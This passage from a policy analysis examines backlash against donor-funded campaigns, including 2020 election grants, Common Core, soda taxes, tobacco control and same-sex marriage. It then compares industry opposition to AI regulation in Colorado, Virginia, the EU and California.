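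Before the 2020 election, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life and $50 million to the Center for Election Innovation & Research, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislation governing private funding for election administration in the United States, 2026*. State and local governments fund most of the cost of American elections, and officials suddenly had to run one during a pandemic. Any local election office could apply for a grant, and more than 2,500 received one, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Private Funding Bans*. The average grant was roughly $140,000, for staff, training and equipment.

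Republicans objected that most of the money had gone to Democratic strongholds and helped Joe Biden win. Capital Research Center also complained that less than 1% of the funds had gone on protective equipment, and took this as a sign that the pandemic was an excuse. That is weak evidence of bad faith, since an office handling many postal ballots mostly needs people and machines. But many people dislike a billionaire paying for vote counting, however the money is spent and whichever side benefits.

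State legislatures acted quickly. When The Fulcrum counted 15 states with bans, all but Kansas and Kentucky had Republican governors. The Kansas legislature had overridden a Democratic governor's veto. By July 2025, 29 states had banned or limited private election money, according to Ballotpedia's *Laws governing the private funding of elections*. Some allow narrow exceptions. West Virginia lets its secretary of state accept gifts into a special fund, and Tennessee and Texas let local offices take private money if certain state officials consent.

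#### Did the grants help Democrats?

A simple comparison of counties can't settle the question, because Democratic counties were more likely to apply for grants. If they then voted for Biden, that might show only that they were Democratic to begin with. Lal and Thompson (2023), in *Did Private Election Administration Funding Advantage Democrats in 2020?*, dealt with this by using synthetic controls, which work as follows:

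1. Collect records of which counties received grants, together with their past election results and turnout.
2. Combine counties without grants, giving some more weight than others, until their average past results and turnout match those of the counties with grants.
3. Compare the two groups in 2020. If they had moved together before, a gap that opens in 2020 is an estimate of the grants' effect.

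In the version they published in 2024, Lal and Thompson estimated that a grant raised the Democratic share of the vote by between 0.02 and 0.36 percentage points, depending on the method. They found almost no effect on turnout and concluded that the grants' effects were probably too small to have changed who won the presidency.

The upper estimate could matter in a state as close as Georgia, which Biden won by about a quarter of a point. The method also assumes that nothing else in 2020 made the counties with grants diverge from their matches, but officials who applied for grants may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Still, the study is much better evidence than a list of which cities got the most money, and it doesn't support the claim that the grants bought the election.

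The finding came too late to matter much, since most of the restrictions were already law when Lal and Thompson posted their first version in October 2023. It might not have changed many minds anyway. Surveys in *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections* (Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves, 2026) show that Americans are more wary than supportive of private election money. Thompson himself said that election administration raises "important values questions" apart from who gains.

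#### Who paid for the bans

Zuckerberg and Chan had already given the money, so the bans had little effect on them. The bans mainly hurt election offices and any later donors who might have helped them, whatever their politics. Tan, Yoder and Sullivan (2024) describe American elections as chronically underfunded. They are not neutral, since they work for the Center for Election Innovation & Research, which had received the $50 million, but many local officials did apply for the grants. Nobody seems to have estimated how much private money the bans have kept away, and without a pandemic to prompt donations, it might not have been much.

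The grants played a far larger part in causing this backlash than Ford's did in causing the 1969 Act. Election offices had occasionally accepted private gifts before 2020 without legislators in dozens of states rushing to stop them. Biden's victory and Donald Trump's refusal to accept it did much to turn the grants into a national grievance. A donor could not have known the result in advance, but could have foreseen that the losing side in a close election would scrutinize who had paid for it.

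### Lawyers in attorneys general's offices

The case most like the AI fellowships began in August 2017, when New York University's law school opened the State Energy & Environmental Impact Center with $6.1 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation. The centre offered to pay for experienced lawyers to work for state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, who can sue companies or the federal government. Salaries ranged from $75,000 to $149,483 for a two-year commitment, according to The Washington Times (2018). By October 2018, 14 of these lawyers worked in nine states and Washington, D.C., according to RealClearInvestigations (2018).

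They worked on energy and the environment, often against the Trump administration. Two helped with Connecticut's lawsuit against Exxon. Another represented Washington, D.C., in four environmental lawsuits and helped write more than two dozen letters urging stronger federal climate rules, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Republicans Probe Bloomberg-Backed NYU Climate Program*.

In *Law Enforcement for Rent*, a report for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Horner objected that a private donor was hiring public prosecutors. The offices hosting the lawyers had agreed that the lawyers were there to advance "progressive" positions on energy and climate, promised to send regular reports about their work, and confirmed that the work would not get done without the donor's money. Horner thought the arrangement fell in a legal grey area.

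New Mexico's attorney general replied through a spokesman that the university did not supervise, direct or control anyone in the office. That may well be true, but it doesn't fully answer Horner. An attorney general who gets a free lawyer for climate cases, and none for consumer fraud, will probably bring more climate cases even if the donor gives no instructions.

In July 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025) opened an inquiry with a letter to the centre asking about the clean-energy executives on its advisory council and its agreement with Minnesota. The letter did not change any law. New York's attorney general was still advertising for one of the centre's lawyers in November 2024.

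| | Bloomberg-funded lawyers | Horizon's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary | New York University | Horizon |
| Declared aim | Support for "progressive legal and policy positions" on energy and climate | No policy aim, though its first funder sought people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks |
| Who hosts them | Democratic attorneys general | Congressional offices of both parties, agencies and think tanks |
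| What they do | Act for the state, including in court | Mostly research, drafting and advice |
| What the host agrees to | To use the lawyer for the centre's subjects and report on the work | To take a full-time fellow and agree the work with him or her |
| Response in Congress | House inquiry in 2025 | Senate letters in 2024 |

The lawyers are easier to attack than the congressional fellows on almost every row of the table. They use the state's power directly, whereas a congressional fellow has to persuade somebody who does. They also serve a declared political side. Only Democratic attorneys general hosted them, so no Republican attorney general had a reason to defend the programme.

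Horizon is no less vulnerable to criticism of its choice of subject or to suspicions about money. The committee's complaint that clean-energy executives could gain from the lawyers' work closely resembles Tim Stretton's complaint about Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In both cases the donor probably acted out of conviction, and critics pointed to the commercial interests of the donor's associates.

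The legal structure of both programmes also dates from 1969. That spring, the public learned that Abe Fortas, a Supreme Court justice, had accepted a $20,000 yearly retainer from the family foundation of a financier who later went to prison. Senator John Williams of Delaware proposed ending the tax exemption of any foundation that paid or hired a senior official, including one who had left office within the past two years, and taxing the payment to the official at 100%. Bundy testified at the Senate Finance Committee's hearing on the bill, published as *Improper Payments by Private Foundations to Government Officials* (1969).

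Congress chose a milder rule, which taxes most foundation payments to government officials as forbidden self-dealing. The rule does not apply when a foundation supports an independent organisation that then pays an official. According to the IRS's *Indirect self-dealing*, the foundation must not control that organisation or earmark the money for a named official. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires the organisation to choose the official "completely independently" of the foundation.

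The rule may not cover fellows on outside salaries, many of whom would not count as officials. But it explains why a cautious foundation would want an intermediary like Horizon, an arrangement David Skaggs took for an attempt to hide the source of the money. It also makes both programmes' early arrangements look less careful than they might have been, since someone from Bloomberg Philanthropies sat on the advisory council that helped guide the law school's centre, and Horizon's founders started their fellowship while consulting for Open Philanthropy. If Congress decided to stop donors paying for government staff, the simplest way would be to extend the rule to fellows and remove the exception for independent organisations. That would also affect foundations that pay for fellows in health or climate policy.

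## Foundation-backed policies that were reversed and some that lasted

Few campaigns end with new restrictions on their donors. More often, opponents undo a policy that donors paid to get adopted. Failures attract more attention than successes, so a funder could easily and mistakenly conclude that every ambitious campaign ends badly. Shared school standards and taxes on sugary drinks both lost ground after foundations backed them, but tobacco control and same-sex marriage kept most of what they won against equally determined opponents.

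### Why some policies draw organised opponents

The political scientist Eric Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traced American policy fights from 1960 to 2019 and argued that opponents need three things at once:

1. A motive: the policy takes away, or seems to take away, something they value, such as money or social standing.
2. The means: they have enough money, members or organisation to keep fighting.
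3. An opportunity: there is a court, legislature or election in which they could win.

Opponents of a policy in the United States have many opportunities to reverse it, because those who lose in one place can look for friendlier officials in another. But plenty of policies provoke no such fight. One of Patashnik's examples is the government's bailout of savings and loan associations, which probably met little resistance because no single taxpayer lost enough to organise against it.

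In a review of *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) objected that Patashnik's definition of backlash includes ordinary interest-group politics, such as patients complaining about the cost of their health insurance. SoRelle would reserve the word for fights over lost status. The distinction is useful to a funder because a company defending its sales will probably stop when the fight costs more than it saves, whereas people defending their place in society may continue even then.

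### The Common Core school standards

The Common Core lists the maths and English skills that pupils should have by the end of each school year. In the summer of 2008 two of its advocates, Gene Wilhoit and David Coleman, asked Bill and Melinda Gates to pay for it. Lyndsey Layton reported in The Washington Post that the Gates Foundation spent more than $200 million on developing the standards and building political support for them. It gave grants to both big teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce, and think tanks on the left and right. The conservative Thomas B. Fordham Institute received $959,116 for a study that called the proposed standards "clearly superior" to many existing state standards.

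Within two years, 45 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the Common Core standards. The Obama administration sped this up by using economic stimulus money to reward states that signed on. In many states, legislators never voted on the change, and Kentucky adopted the standards before the final draft was published. Gates Foundation grants had won over most of the organisations that might have started a public debate, so few parents heard one until the standards affected their children's homework.

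Local Tea Party groups began protesting against the Common Core standards in the summer of 2013, and some opponents called them "Obamacore". Jochim and Lavery (2016) found that Republicans in state legislatures objected first, and that Democrats and their allies joined them as schools put the standards into practice. Many teachers had no suitable textbooks. According to *Gates Chief Acknowledges Common-Core Missteps* (Loewus, 2016), the anger was greatest where officials used pupils' scores on the new tests to judge teachers.

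Education Next's *Ten-year Trends in Public Opinion From the EdNext Poll* (2016) shows how far support fell. These percentages leave out people who took neither side:

| Group | Support in 2013 | Support in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% | 50% |
| Republicans | 82% | 39% |
| Democrats | 86% | 60% |
| Teachers | 87% | 44% |

The pollsters also asked a random half of the 2016 sample about standards "that are the same across the states", without naming the Common Core. Two-thirds of those with an opinion were in favour, compared with half when the question used the name. The name lowered support by 22 percentage points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats.

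Most states that adopted the Common Core standards kept them, even though the standards' reputation suffered. By 2017, eight of the adopting states had moved to repeal them and 21 others had revised them or were doing so, mostly in minor ways, according to CBS News' *Common Core used widely, despite continuing debate*. Illinois kept the wording but changed the name. In Oklahoma, Governor Mary Fallin signed a repeal less than six months after defending the standards in a speech.

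Supporters of the Common Core standards produced much of the evidence that they survived. Education Week (2017) describes a review of 24 states' revised standards by Achieve, a nonprofit that had helped lead the campaign for the Common Core and took most of its review criteria from it. Achieve found that 20 of the states had kept every feature it looked for in English, but it found more gaps in maths. Reichle (2025), in *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures in many*, reports that dozens of states still use the maths standards, but the article is from a news site that the Gates Foundation helps fund. The supporters are probably right that the standards survived, because a critic agrees with them. In The Conversation's *Betsy DeVos said Common Core was dead*, a political scientist who thinks the standards have soured people on public education says they are "very much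 alive".

The shared tests did not last nearly as well. Education Week (2019) reported that only half the states were still taking part in 2014, a year before the tests were ready, and only a third by 2019. Most states left because the tests were long and expensive, but suspicion of the federal government also played a part. In 2015 Congress barred the federal government from promoting any set of standards, which ruled out the kind of help that had made adoption so fast. The campaign fits the definition of backlash in one respect, because anyone who wants national standards now has a harder job than Wilhoit and Coleman had in 2008.

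It is hard to say how much of this the Gates Foundation caused. Opponents objected more to the federal incentives than to the foundation's money, although some teachers' groups suspected that Microsoft would profit, which Gates denied. But much of the harm came from the rush, which the foundation's money made possible. The foundation's chief executive, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, admitted in 2016 that it had "missed an early opportunity" to involve teachers, parents and communities.

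Common Core's benefits may not have been worth the trouble. Education Next's *Common Core Has Not Worked* cites a federally funded 2019 study which found that standards of this kind had slightly worsened some test results. No study the article describes found a clear benefit.

### Soda taxes

Michael Bloomberg has spent heavily on campaigns for local taxes on sugary drinks. The drinks industry spent tens of millions of dollars opposing such taxes in San Francisco, Oakland and Albany, California, but lost the votes there in November 2016, according to the magazine Governing. That month the board of Cook County, which includes Chicago, narrowly passed a tax of a penny an ounce.

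A lawsuit by retailers delayed Cook County's tax on sweetened drinks until 2 August 2017. The tax added 68 cents to the price of a two-litre bottle, according to BCLP's *Cook County Retailers Cheer Repeal of Soda Tax That Spurred Class-Action Lawsuits* (2017). It also covered diet drinks, which made the health argument harder to believe. On 11 October the board voted 15 to 2 to repeal the tax, according to diaTribe's *Illinois' Cook County (Including Chicago) Votes to Repeal Tax on Sweetened Beverages* (2017). The repeal left the county's budget short by $200 million a year.

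Bloomberg lost the fight over Chicago's soda tax by a wide margin despite spending at least as much as the soda industry's coalition. MediaPost's *Big soda wins big as Chicago kills soda tax* quotes the Chicago Tribune's estimates that Bloomberg had spent more than $10 million on advertising and the coalition more than $3.2 million. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Chicago just repealed its brand new soda tax* (2017) describes the two campaigns as equally expensive. The coalition also paid people $11 an hour to collect signatures in commissioners' own districts, a year before every commissioner faced re-election.

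Philadelphia's tax survived even though it was higher, at 1.5 cents an ounce, and covered diet drinks too. An industry poll of nearly 1,600 Philadelphia voters found 62% in favour of repeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chicago area cans soda tax in win for beverage industry* (2017), but council sources thought a repeal vote unlikely. The most likely reason is that Philadelphia had promised much of the money to free preschool places, so repeal would have hurt particular families. Cook County mostly needed the money to balance its budget, and few residents could name anything the tax had bought them.

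Cook County's repeal was more a defeat than a backlash, because it put the campaign back where it had started. The outcome in California the next year was worse. The drinks industry paid to collect signatures for a ballot measure that would have made it much harder for cities to raise any tax, then offered to withdraw it if the legislature banned new local soda taxes. Legislators gave in, and in June 2018 Governor Jerry Brown signed a ban that runs until the end of 2030. Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047, compared the industry's tactic to aiming a nuclear weapon at the state's government.

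The four California cities that already had soda taxes kept them, but the state barred every other city from passing one, including cities that had never taken Bloomberg's money. Michigan and Arizona had already passed similar bans, and Washington State's voters approved one that November. The industry used preemption, as opponents of state AI laws have since tried to do in Congress.

The soda industry would have fought soda taxes whoever paid for the campaigns, but it had little reason to seek statewide bans on local taxes while they kept failing. Bloomberg's money helped the taxes start to pass, so the bans were partly a response to his success. The bans have not held completely. A California appeals court struck down the penalty behind the state's ban in 2023, and Santa Cruz voters approved a new soda tax in 2024.

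### Tobacco control

From 1991 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health funder, spent nearly $700 million over about two decades on research, state anti-smoking coalitions and a national advocacy group that became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Tobacco companies, which were richer than the drinks industry and had more to lose, fought back in ways that AI safety groups would recognise. They accused a government anti-smoking programme of illegal lobbying, and in 1998 they spent about $40 million on advertising to defeat a Senate bill.

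Tobacco companies also used preemption long before the drinks industry did. At the end of 2004, 19 states barred local governments from passing their own smoking rules for at least some workplaces or restaurants. Health groups campaigned against these preemption laws and often refused to support state laws that included preemption. By the end of 2009, the number of states had fallen to 12.

Critics had reason to suspect the foundation too, because its wealth came from shares in Johnson & Johnson, which sold products to help people quit smoking. Smokers' rights campaigners pointed this out, but the accusation never became a serious political problem, perhaps because almost everyone already accepted that smoking kills.

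The 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco also drew an accusation of regulatory capture. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law. Its competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it hard for smaller brands to catch up. The complaint was plausible, but the law is still in force.

The share of American adults who smoke fell from about a quarter in 1990 to under 12% in 2022. Foundations deserve only some of the credit, because higher taxes also mattered, as did the lawsuits that forced tobacco companies to publish their internal documents and pay the states more than $200 billion. But the decline helps explain why the policies lasted, since each year there were fewer smokers to object to the next restriction.

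### Same-sex marriage

Donors to the campaign for same-sex marriage faced a backlash almost at once. In June 2003, leaders of the Christian right formed what became the Arlington Group, which grew to 70 organisations and worked closely with President Bush's re-election campaign, according to *Elite Mobilization* (2019). Massachusetts' highest court legalised same-sex marriage that November. In 2004, voters in 13 states amended their constitutions to ban it, and about 30 states eventually had such bans.

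Several foundations responded in 2004 by pooling money in the Civil Marriage Collaborative. By its own final count, the collaborative and its members spent $153 million over eleven years on state campaigns, research and public persuasion. In June 2015 the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, overriding every ban.

#### Do gains in gay rights turn the public against gay people?

Many people had warned that courts were moving too fast and would turn the public against gay rights. The political scientists Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes, Matthew Incantalupo and Charles Anthony Smith tested this in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), which defined opinion backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the status quo.

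Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They recruited 2,402 people over twelve days through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.
2. They randomly assigned each person one of four invented news stories. In two of them Oregon legalised gay marriage, either through a court or through its legislature. The third was about a gay pride parade. The fourth, on gun control, served as the comparison.
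3. They then asked how warmly people felt towards gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

Readers of the three stories on gay rights were no more hostile than readers of the gun control story. This was true even of evangelical Christians and people who believe strongly in social hierarchy, the groups the researchers most expected to react. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash even among*, call the results "unambiguous".

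An invented story about Oregon might not threaten people elsewhere, so the researchers also used a real event. On 26 June 2013 the Supreme Court allowed same-sex marriage to resume in California and struck down most of a federal law against recognising it. In the following days the researchers gave a new sample the gun control story and the same questions, and the answers barely differed from those collected before the rulings. In an earlier comparison, *Should we fear opinion backlash on gay marriage* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) found that people seemed slightly warmer towards gays and lesbians after the Court's hearings than before them.

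The first experiment is the stronger of the two because random assignment makes the groups comparable. People on Mechanical Turk are not typical Americans, but the researchers reached the same conclusion from national survey data. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016) compared surveys from before and after states extended marriage to same-sex couples and also found no large or lasting negative reaction.

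The main weakness is that a survey taken days after a ruling can't show how people might react to a long campaign against it. Donovan and Tolbert, in *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?*, surveyed the same people over time and found that religious people in states that had voted on same-sex marriage felt colder towards gays and lesbians after the campaign. Other studies found that support for gay rights dipped after the court rulings of 2003.

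#### How opponents can win without changing minds

Iowa shows that steady public opinion does not protect against organised opponents. In April 2009 the state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, when only about 27% of Iowans supported it. Support rose slightly after the ruling and reached about 36% by March 2011. But in November 2010 voters removed all three justices on the ballot, the first to lose a retention vote in the 48 years Iowa had held them.

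Bishin and the same three colleagues report in *Elite Mobilization* that the campaign against the justices raised $990,851 from six contributions, with only about 18% of the money coming from within Iowa. By comparison, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, who lost by nearly 31 points that year, had 1,623 donors. Organisers recruited more than a hundred pastors to preach against the justices and told religious conservatives to turn the ballot over, because the judicial contests were on the back. Turnout in those contests rose most in counties with many evangelical Christians.

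The justices' defenders made their opponents' task easier by first organising as a 501(c)(3) charity, which could not campaign. A group that could did not start advertising until less than three weeks before the vote.

The donations show who paid for the campaign, but they don't prove that the voters' objections came from it. Most Iowans already disagreed with the ruling, so the organisers only had to persuade existing opponents to vote. A funder who watched the polls would have seen support growing and missed the risk of a backlash.

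### What helped a policy last

Patashnik's three conditions were present in all four campaigns:

| Policy | Motive | Means | Opportunity | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Core | Teachers judged by new tests; loss of local control | Tea Party groups and teachers' unions | State legislatures and regular reviews of standards | Content mostly kept; name and shared tests often dropped |
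| Soda taxes | Lower sales; higher prices | Drinks industry money | Courts, county boards, state legislatures and ballot measures | Repealed in Cook County; several city taxes survive; bans in some states |
| Tobacco control | Lower sales; limits on smokers | Tobacco industry money | Courts, Congress and state preemption | In force and mostly stronger |
| Same-sex marriage | Religious belief and social status | Churches and a few large donors | State ballot measures and votes on judges | Legal nationwide since 2015 |

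The conditions explain why each campaign met opposition, but not why two fared better. One difference is whether a policy gave people something they would fight to keep. Overturning same-sex marriage would threaten the rights of hundreds of thousands of couples, and in 2022 Congress protected existing marriages with votes from both parties. Few people felt they had such a stake in the Common Core. Patashnik argues in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies are especially exposed when they serve scattered or poorly organised groups. AI safety laws have this weakness in an extreme form, because nobody can identify the people who would have died in a disaster the laws prevented.

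Advocates of same-sex marriage and tobacco control argued their case in public for years before they won nationally. Marriage campaigners lost almost every statewide vote until 2012. The Common Core's advocates got states to adopt the standards before explaining them to the public, and the standards' early popularity misled them. In 2012, 90% of people with an opinion favoured the standards, with no difference between the parties. Gallup found in 2025 that large majorities of both parties want AI safety rules. That support could prove just as fragile, since most people have yet to hear a sustained argument against such rules.

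Four cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the successes had more time. Republican support for same-sex marriage has also fallen in Gallup's polls, from 55% in 2021 to 41% in 2025. Whether a campaign looks successful can depend on when it is judged. Eleven states banned same-sex marriage on one day in November 2004, and a donor who reviewed the campaign that week would have had good reason to stop giving.

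## Whether industry would have opposed AI rules anyway

The drinks industry would have fought soda taxes whoever campaigned for them, and AI companies may be no different. If so, safety donors' funding caused only a small share of the losses from opposition to SB 1047 and its successors. One way to check is to look at who opposed AI rules that safety donors did not back.

### How to compare the bills

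Epidemiologists use a simple formula to calculate how much of a disease an exposure caused, which also works for legislation. If opponents kill or weaken a share *p*₁ of the bills backed by safety funders and a share *p*₀ of similar bills without that backing, the funding caused (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the losses among the backed bills. For example, if those shares were 80% and 60%, the funding would account for 20/80, or a quarter, of the losses.

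It is hard to find similar bills with and without backing from safety donors. These donors favour rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models, and those companies can afford long fights. If safety-backed bills meet fiercer opposition, the burden they impose might explain it better than their backing does. A fair comparison needs bills that put the same kind of burden on the same kind of company, such as liability for harm or a regulator's power to stop a release.

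No two real bills match that well. Legislators in Colorado and Virginia passed bills on discrimination by algorithms with no visible help from safety donors, but those bills applied mostly to employers, lenders, landlords and their software suppliers. The European Union's AI Act is much closer to SB 1047 in what it requires of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but safety groups helped shape it.

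### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 205, from May 2024, covered AI systems that help make "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to guard against discrimination, intentional or not. Businesses also had to tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. A violation could cost up to $20,000.

The bill came partly from the software industry. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill originated in a model bill from an HR technology company. The company, Workday, said it had talked to legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The main sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, said he had drawn on Connecticut's bill.

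IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* lists groups that later defended the law, including Scherer's group, Consumer Reports, the state's trade union federation and Towards Justice, which represents workers. None of them came out of the AI safety movement. Some AI safety money may have reached one of them for other work, but they would have wanted a law on biased hiring software without it.

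Several groups still opposed Colorado's AI bill. The Colorado Technology Association, with more than 300 member companies, called the process "rushed" and the requirements vague. A local club of about 1,450 AI enthusiasts and entrepreneurs testified against the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group that had opposed SB 1047 a month earlier, asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto, arguing that the disclosure rules would stifle innovation.

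The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis, a Democrat, signed it but complained to legislators about a "patchwork" of state laws, which is also the main argument for federal preemption.

The law never took effect. Rodriguez agreed within weeks that it needed changes, but attempts to amend or delay it failed in the spring of 2025, so Polis put it on the agenda of a special session that August. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Michael Simon quotes an Axios Denver count which found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's new bill. Simon treats all 150 as industry lobbyists, but the count seems to cover everyone who tried to influence the bill, including its supporters.

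A deal between consumer groups, unions and businesses collapsed over liability. Rodriguez's bill would have made developers and the businesses using their systems jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full damages from either. Rodriguez told the Senate that big tech companies opposed it because "they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Legislators settled for moving the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Simon concluded that the law had become remarkably hard to undo, but this proved wrong within nine months.

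By April 2026 xAI had sued to block Colorado's AI bias law. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law forced companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while excusing discrimination that promotes diversity. A federal magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

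On 14 May Polis signed a replacement that had passed 34 to 1 and 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). From January 2027 it requires documentation, notices to consumers and human review of adverse decisions. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before the state can sue. Rodriguez told colleagues "I am not happy" with the result but called it a start, according to Axios.

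Even the weaker law has opponents. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve more months after the final rules come out and for an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses.

Colorado therefore moved, as California had, from a law meant to prevent harm to one mostly about disclosure, and it did so without safety donors. xAI supported California's SB 1047, which safety groups sponsored, but sued over Colorado's SB 205, which they did not sponsor, so hostility to safety money was not its motive.

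### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's bill was a narrower version of Colorado's. Companies would not have had to report to the attorney general or make public disclosures, and the sponsor, Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado, took suggestions from business groups. The bill's supporters included the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai* shows only one grant to the group in US tax filings, $32,500 from a media literacy foundation. This is weak evidence that AI safety funders did not support the group, because the filings leave out gifts from individuals.

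On 19 February, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, to veto the bill, saying that nobody had properly analysed its effect on small businesses. ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a network of conservative state legislators, repeated Andreessen Horowitz's argument that such bills punish "Little Tech" and shield "Big Tech" from competition. SB 1047's opponents had made the same accusation of regulatory capture, but this bill had no effective altruists behind it.

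Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March. One reason he gave was the "especially onerous burden" on small firms and start-ups without legal departments (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). SB 1047 would have spared those firms that burden. It is easier to argue against a bill that covers thousands of ordinary businesses than one that covers a handful of AI developers, so a frontier safety bill may meet less opposition from small companies than Virginia's did.

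Some of the opposition had nothing to do with cost or with Open Philanthropy. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because it thought the bill had too many loopholes. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute had warned of a "woke AI train" heading for the states, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025).

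The timing weakens the comparison, though, because Andreessen Horowitz had spent the previous summer fighting SB 1047. Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) describes the firm as an especially aggressive lobbying force in the weeks before the veto. If the firm began watching every statehouse because of the California fight, safety donors share some responsibility for the Virginia veto.

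### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The lobbying over the EU's AI Act came before California's SB 1047, so the fight over that bill can't have caused it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate risky uses of AI such as hiring software. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on developers of "foundation models", which other companies adapt for many purposes. Their June 2023 text would have required developers to show the foreseeable risks their models posed to health, safety and fundamental rights.

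Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held that year. Industry had 84 of them, civil society groups twelve and academics one. A later count by the same group put industry's share for 2023 at 78%. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the meetings come from public registers, and the documents it obtained are specific:

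- Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts. The outside audits that California legislators later dropped from SB 53 would have done a similar job.
- Google wanted no special tier of duties for the most advanced models.
- Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then took it back.

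Two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, probably did more than any of these. Mistral, which had 22 employees, had hired Cédric O, until recently France's digital minister. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries in six months. O helped organise a letter in which 150 companies complained of "disproportionate liability risks". France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models.

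The final deal, in December 2023, removed most of the duties Parliament had proposed. It kept transparency rules for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones above a threshold of computing power, which only GPT-4 then met. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) quotes Mistral's chief executive calling the result "perfectly manageable for us". Air Street Press' *California's AI bill was an avoidable disaster*, published by a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, also credits Mistral's heavy lobbying with removing some of the provisions it disliked.

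The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that also helps fund the Tarbell Center's journalists, did press for the Act to cover general-purpose models. But European digital rights groups wanted strict rules too, and Parliament's draft covered discrimination, copyright and energy use, which were not safety donors' main concerns. The companies' surviving position papers are about cost, trade secrets, copyright and who should carry liability. The companies would have had the same complaints even if the institute had not lobbied.

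### Five fights side by side

| Measure | Safety money behind it | Leading opponents | Main arguments against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 205 | None visible | State technology association, Chamber of Progress; later xAI and the Justice Department | Cost, vague terms, liability, patchwork of state laws | Passed in 2024; narrower law replaced it before it took effect |
| Virginia HB 2094 | None visible | US Chamber of Commerce, ALEC Action; some consumer groups, who wanted more | Burden on small firms, advantage to big ones | Governor's veto, 2025 |
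| EU AI Act, foundation models | Some | Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Aleph Alpha; three governments | Lost competitiveness, cost, liability | Passed without most of the proposed duties |
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google, Meta, senior Democrats | Liability, harm to open models, capture | Governor's veto, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Industry groups | State rules should give way to federal ones | Passed in 2025 without audits and with a tenth of the original maximum penalty |

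Opponents defeated or weakened all five measures, so *p*₁ and *p*₀ in the formula are both 100%, and the funders' share of the losses is zero.

Five cases are far too few to support such a neat answer. If opponents beat only 37% of the bills with little or no safety money, they would still win three out of three about one time in twenty, and the funders' share would be 63%. The count also treats a veto and a lost audit clause as the same thing, and it can't separate the effect of a backer from that of a particular governor. Polis and Youngkin, from different parties, both disliked the same kind of law, while Newsom vetoed one safety-backed bill and signed the next.

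### Fairshake and the data centre votes

The crypto industry's fight against financial regulation shows how AI companies and their investors might have responded to regulation without an AI safety movement. The industry built Fairshake, the super PAC that Leading the Future copied, and Fairshake spent about four times as much on the 2026 midterms as Leading the Future did. Andreessen Horowitz was a major backer of both, so it had already used a super PAC to fight regulation where no philanthropist was warning about catastrophe.

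Fairshake shows that investors will pay for such a campaign, but not that they would have paid for an AI version in 2025. They would have done so only if they feared AI laws, and Colorado's could have been enough. The special session in Denver took place in the same month that Leading the Future launched.

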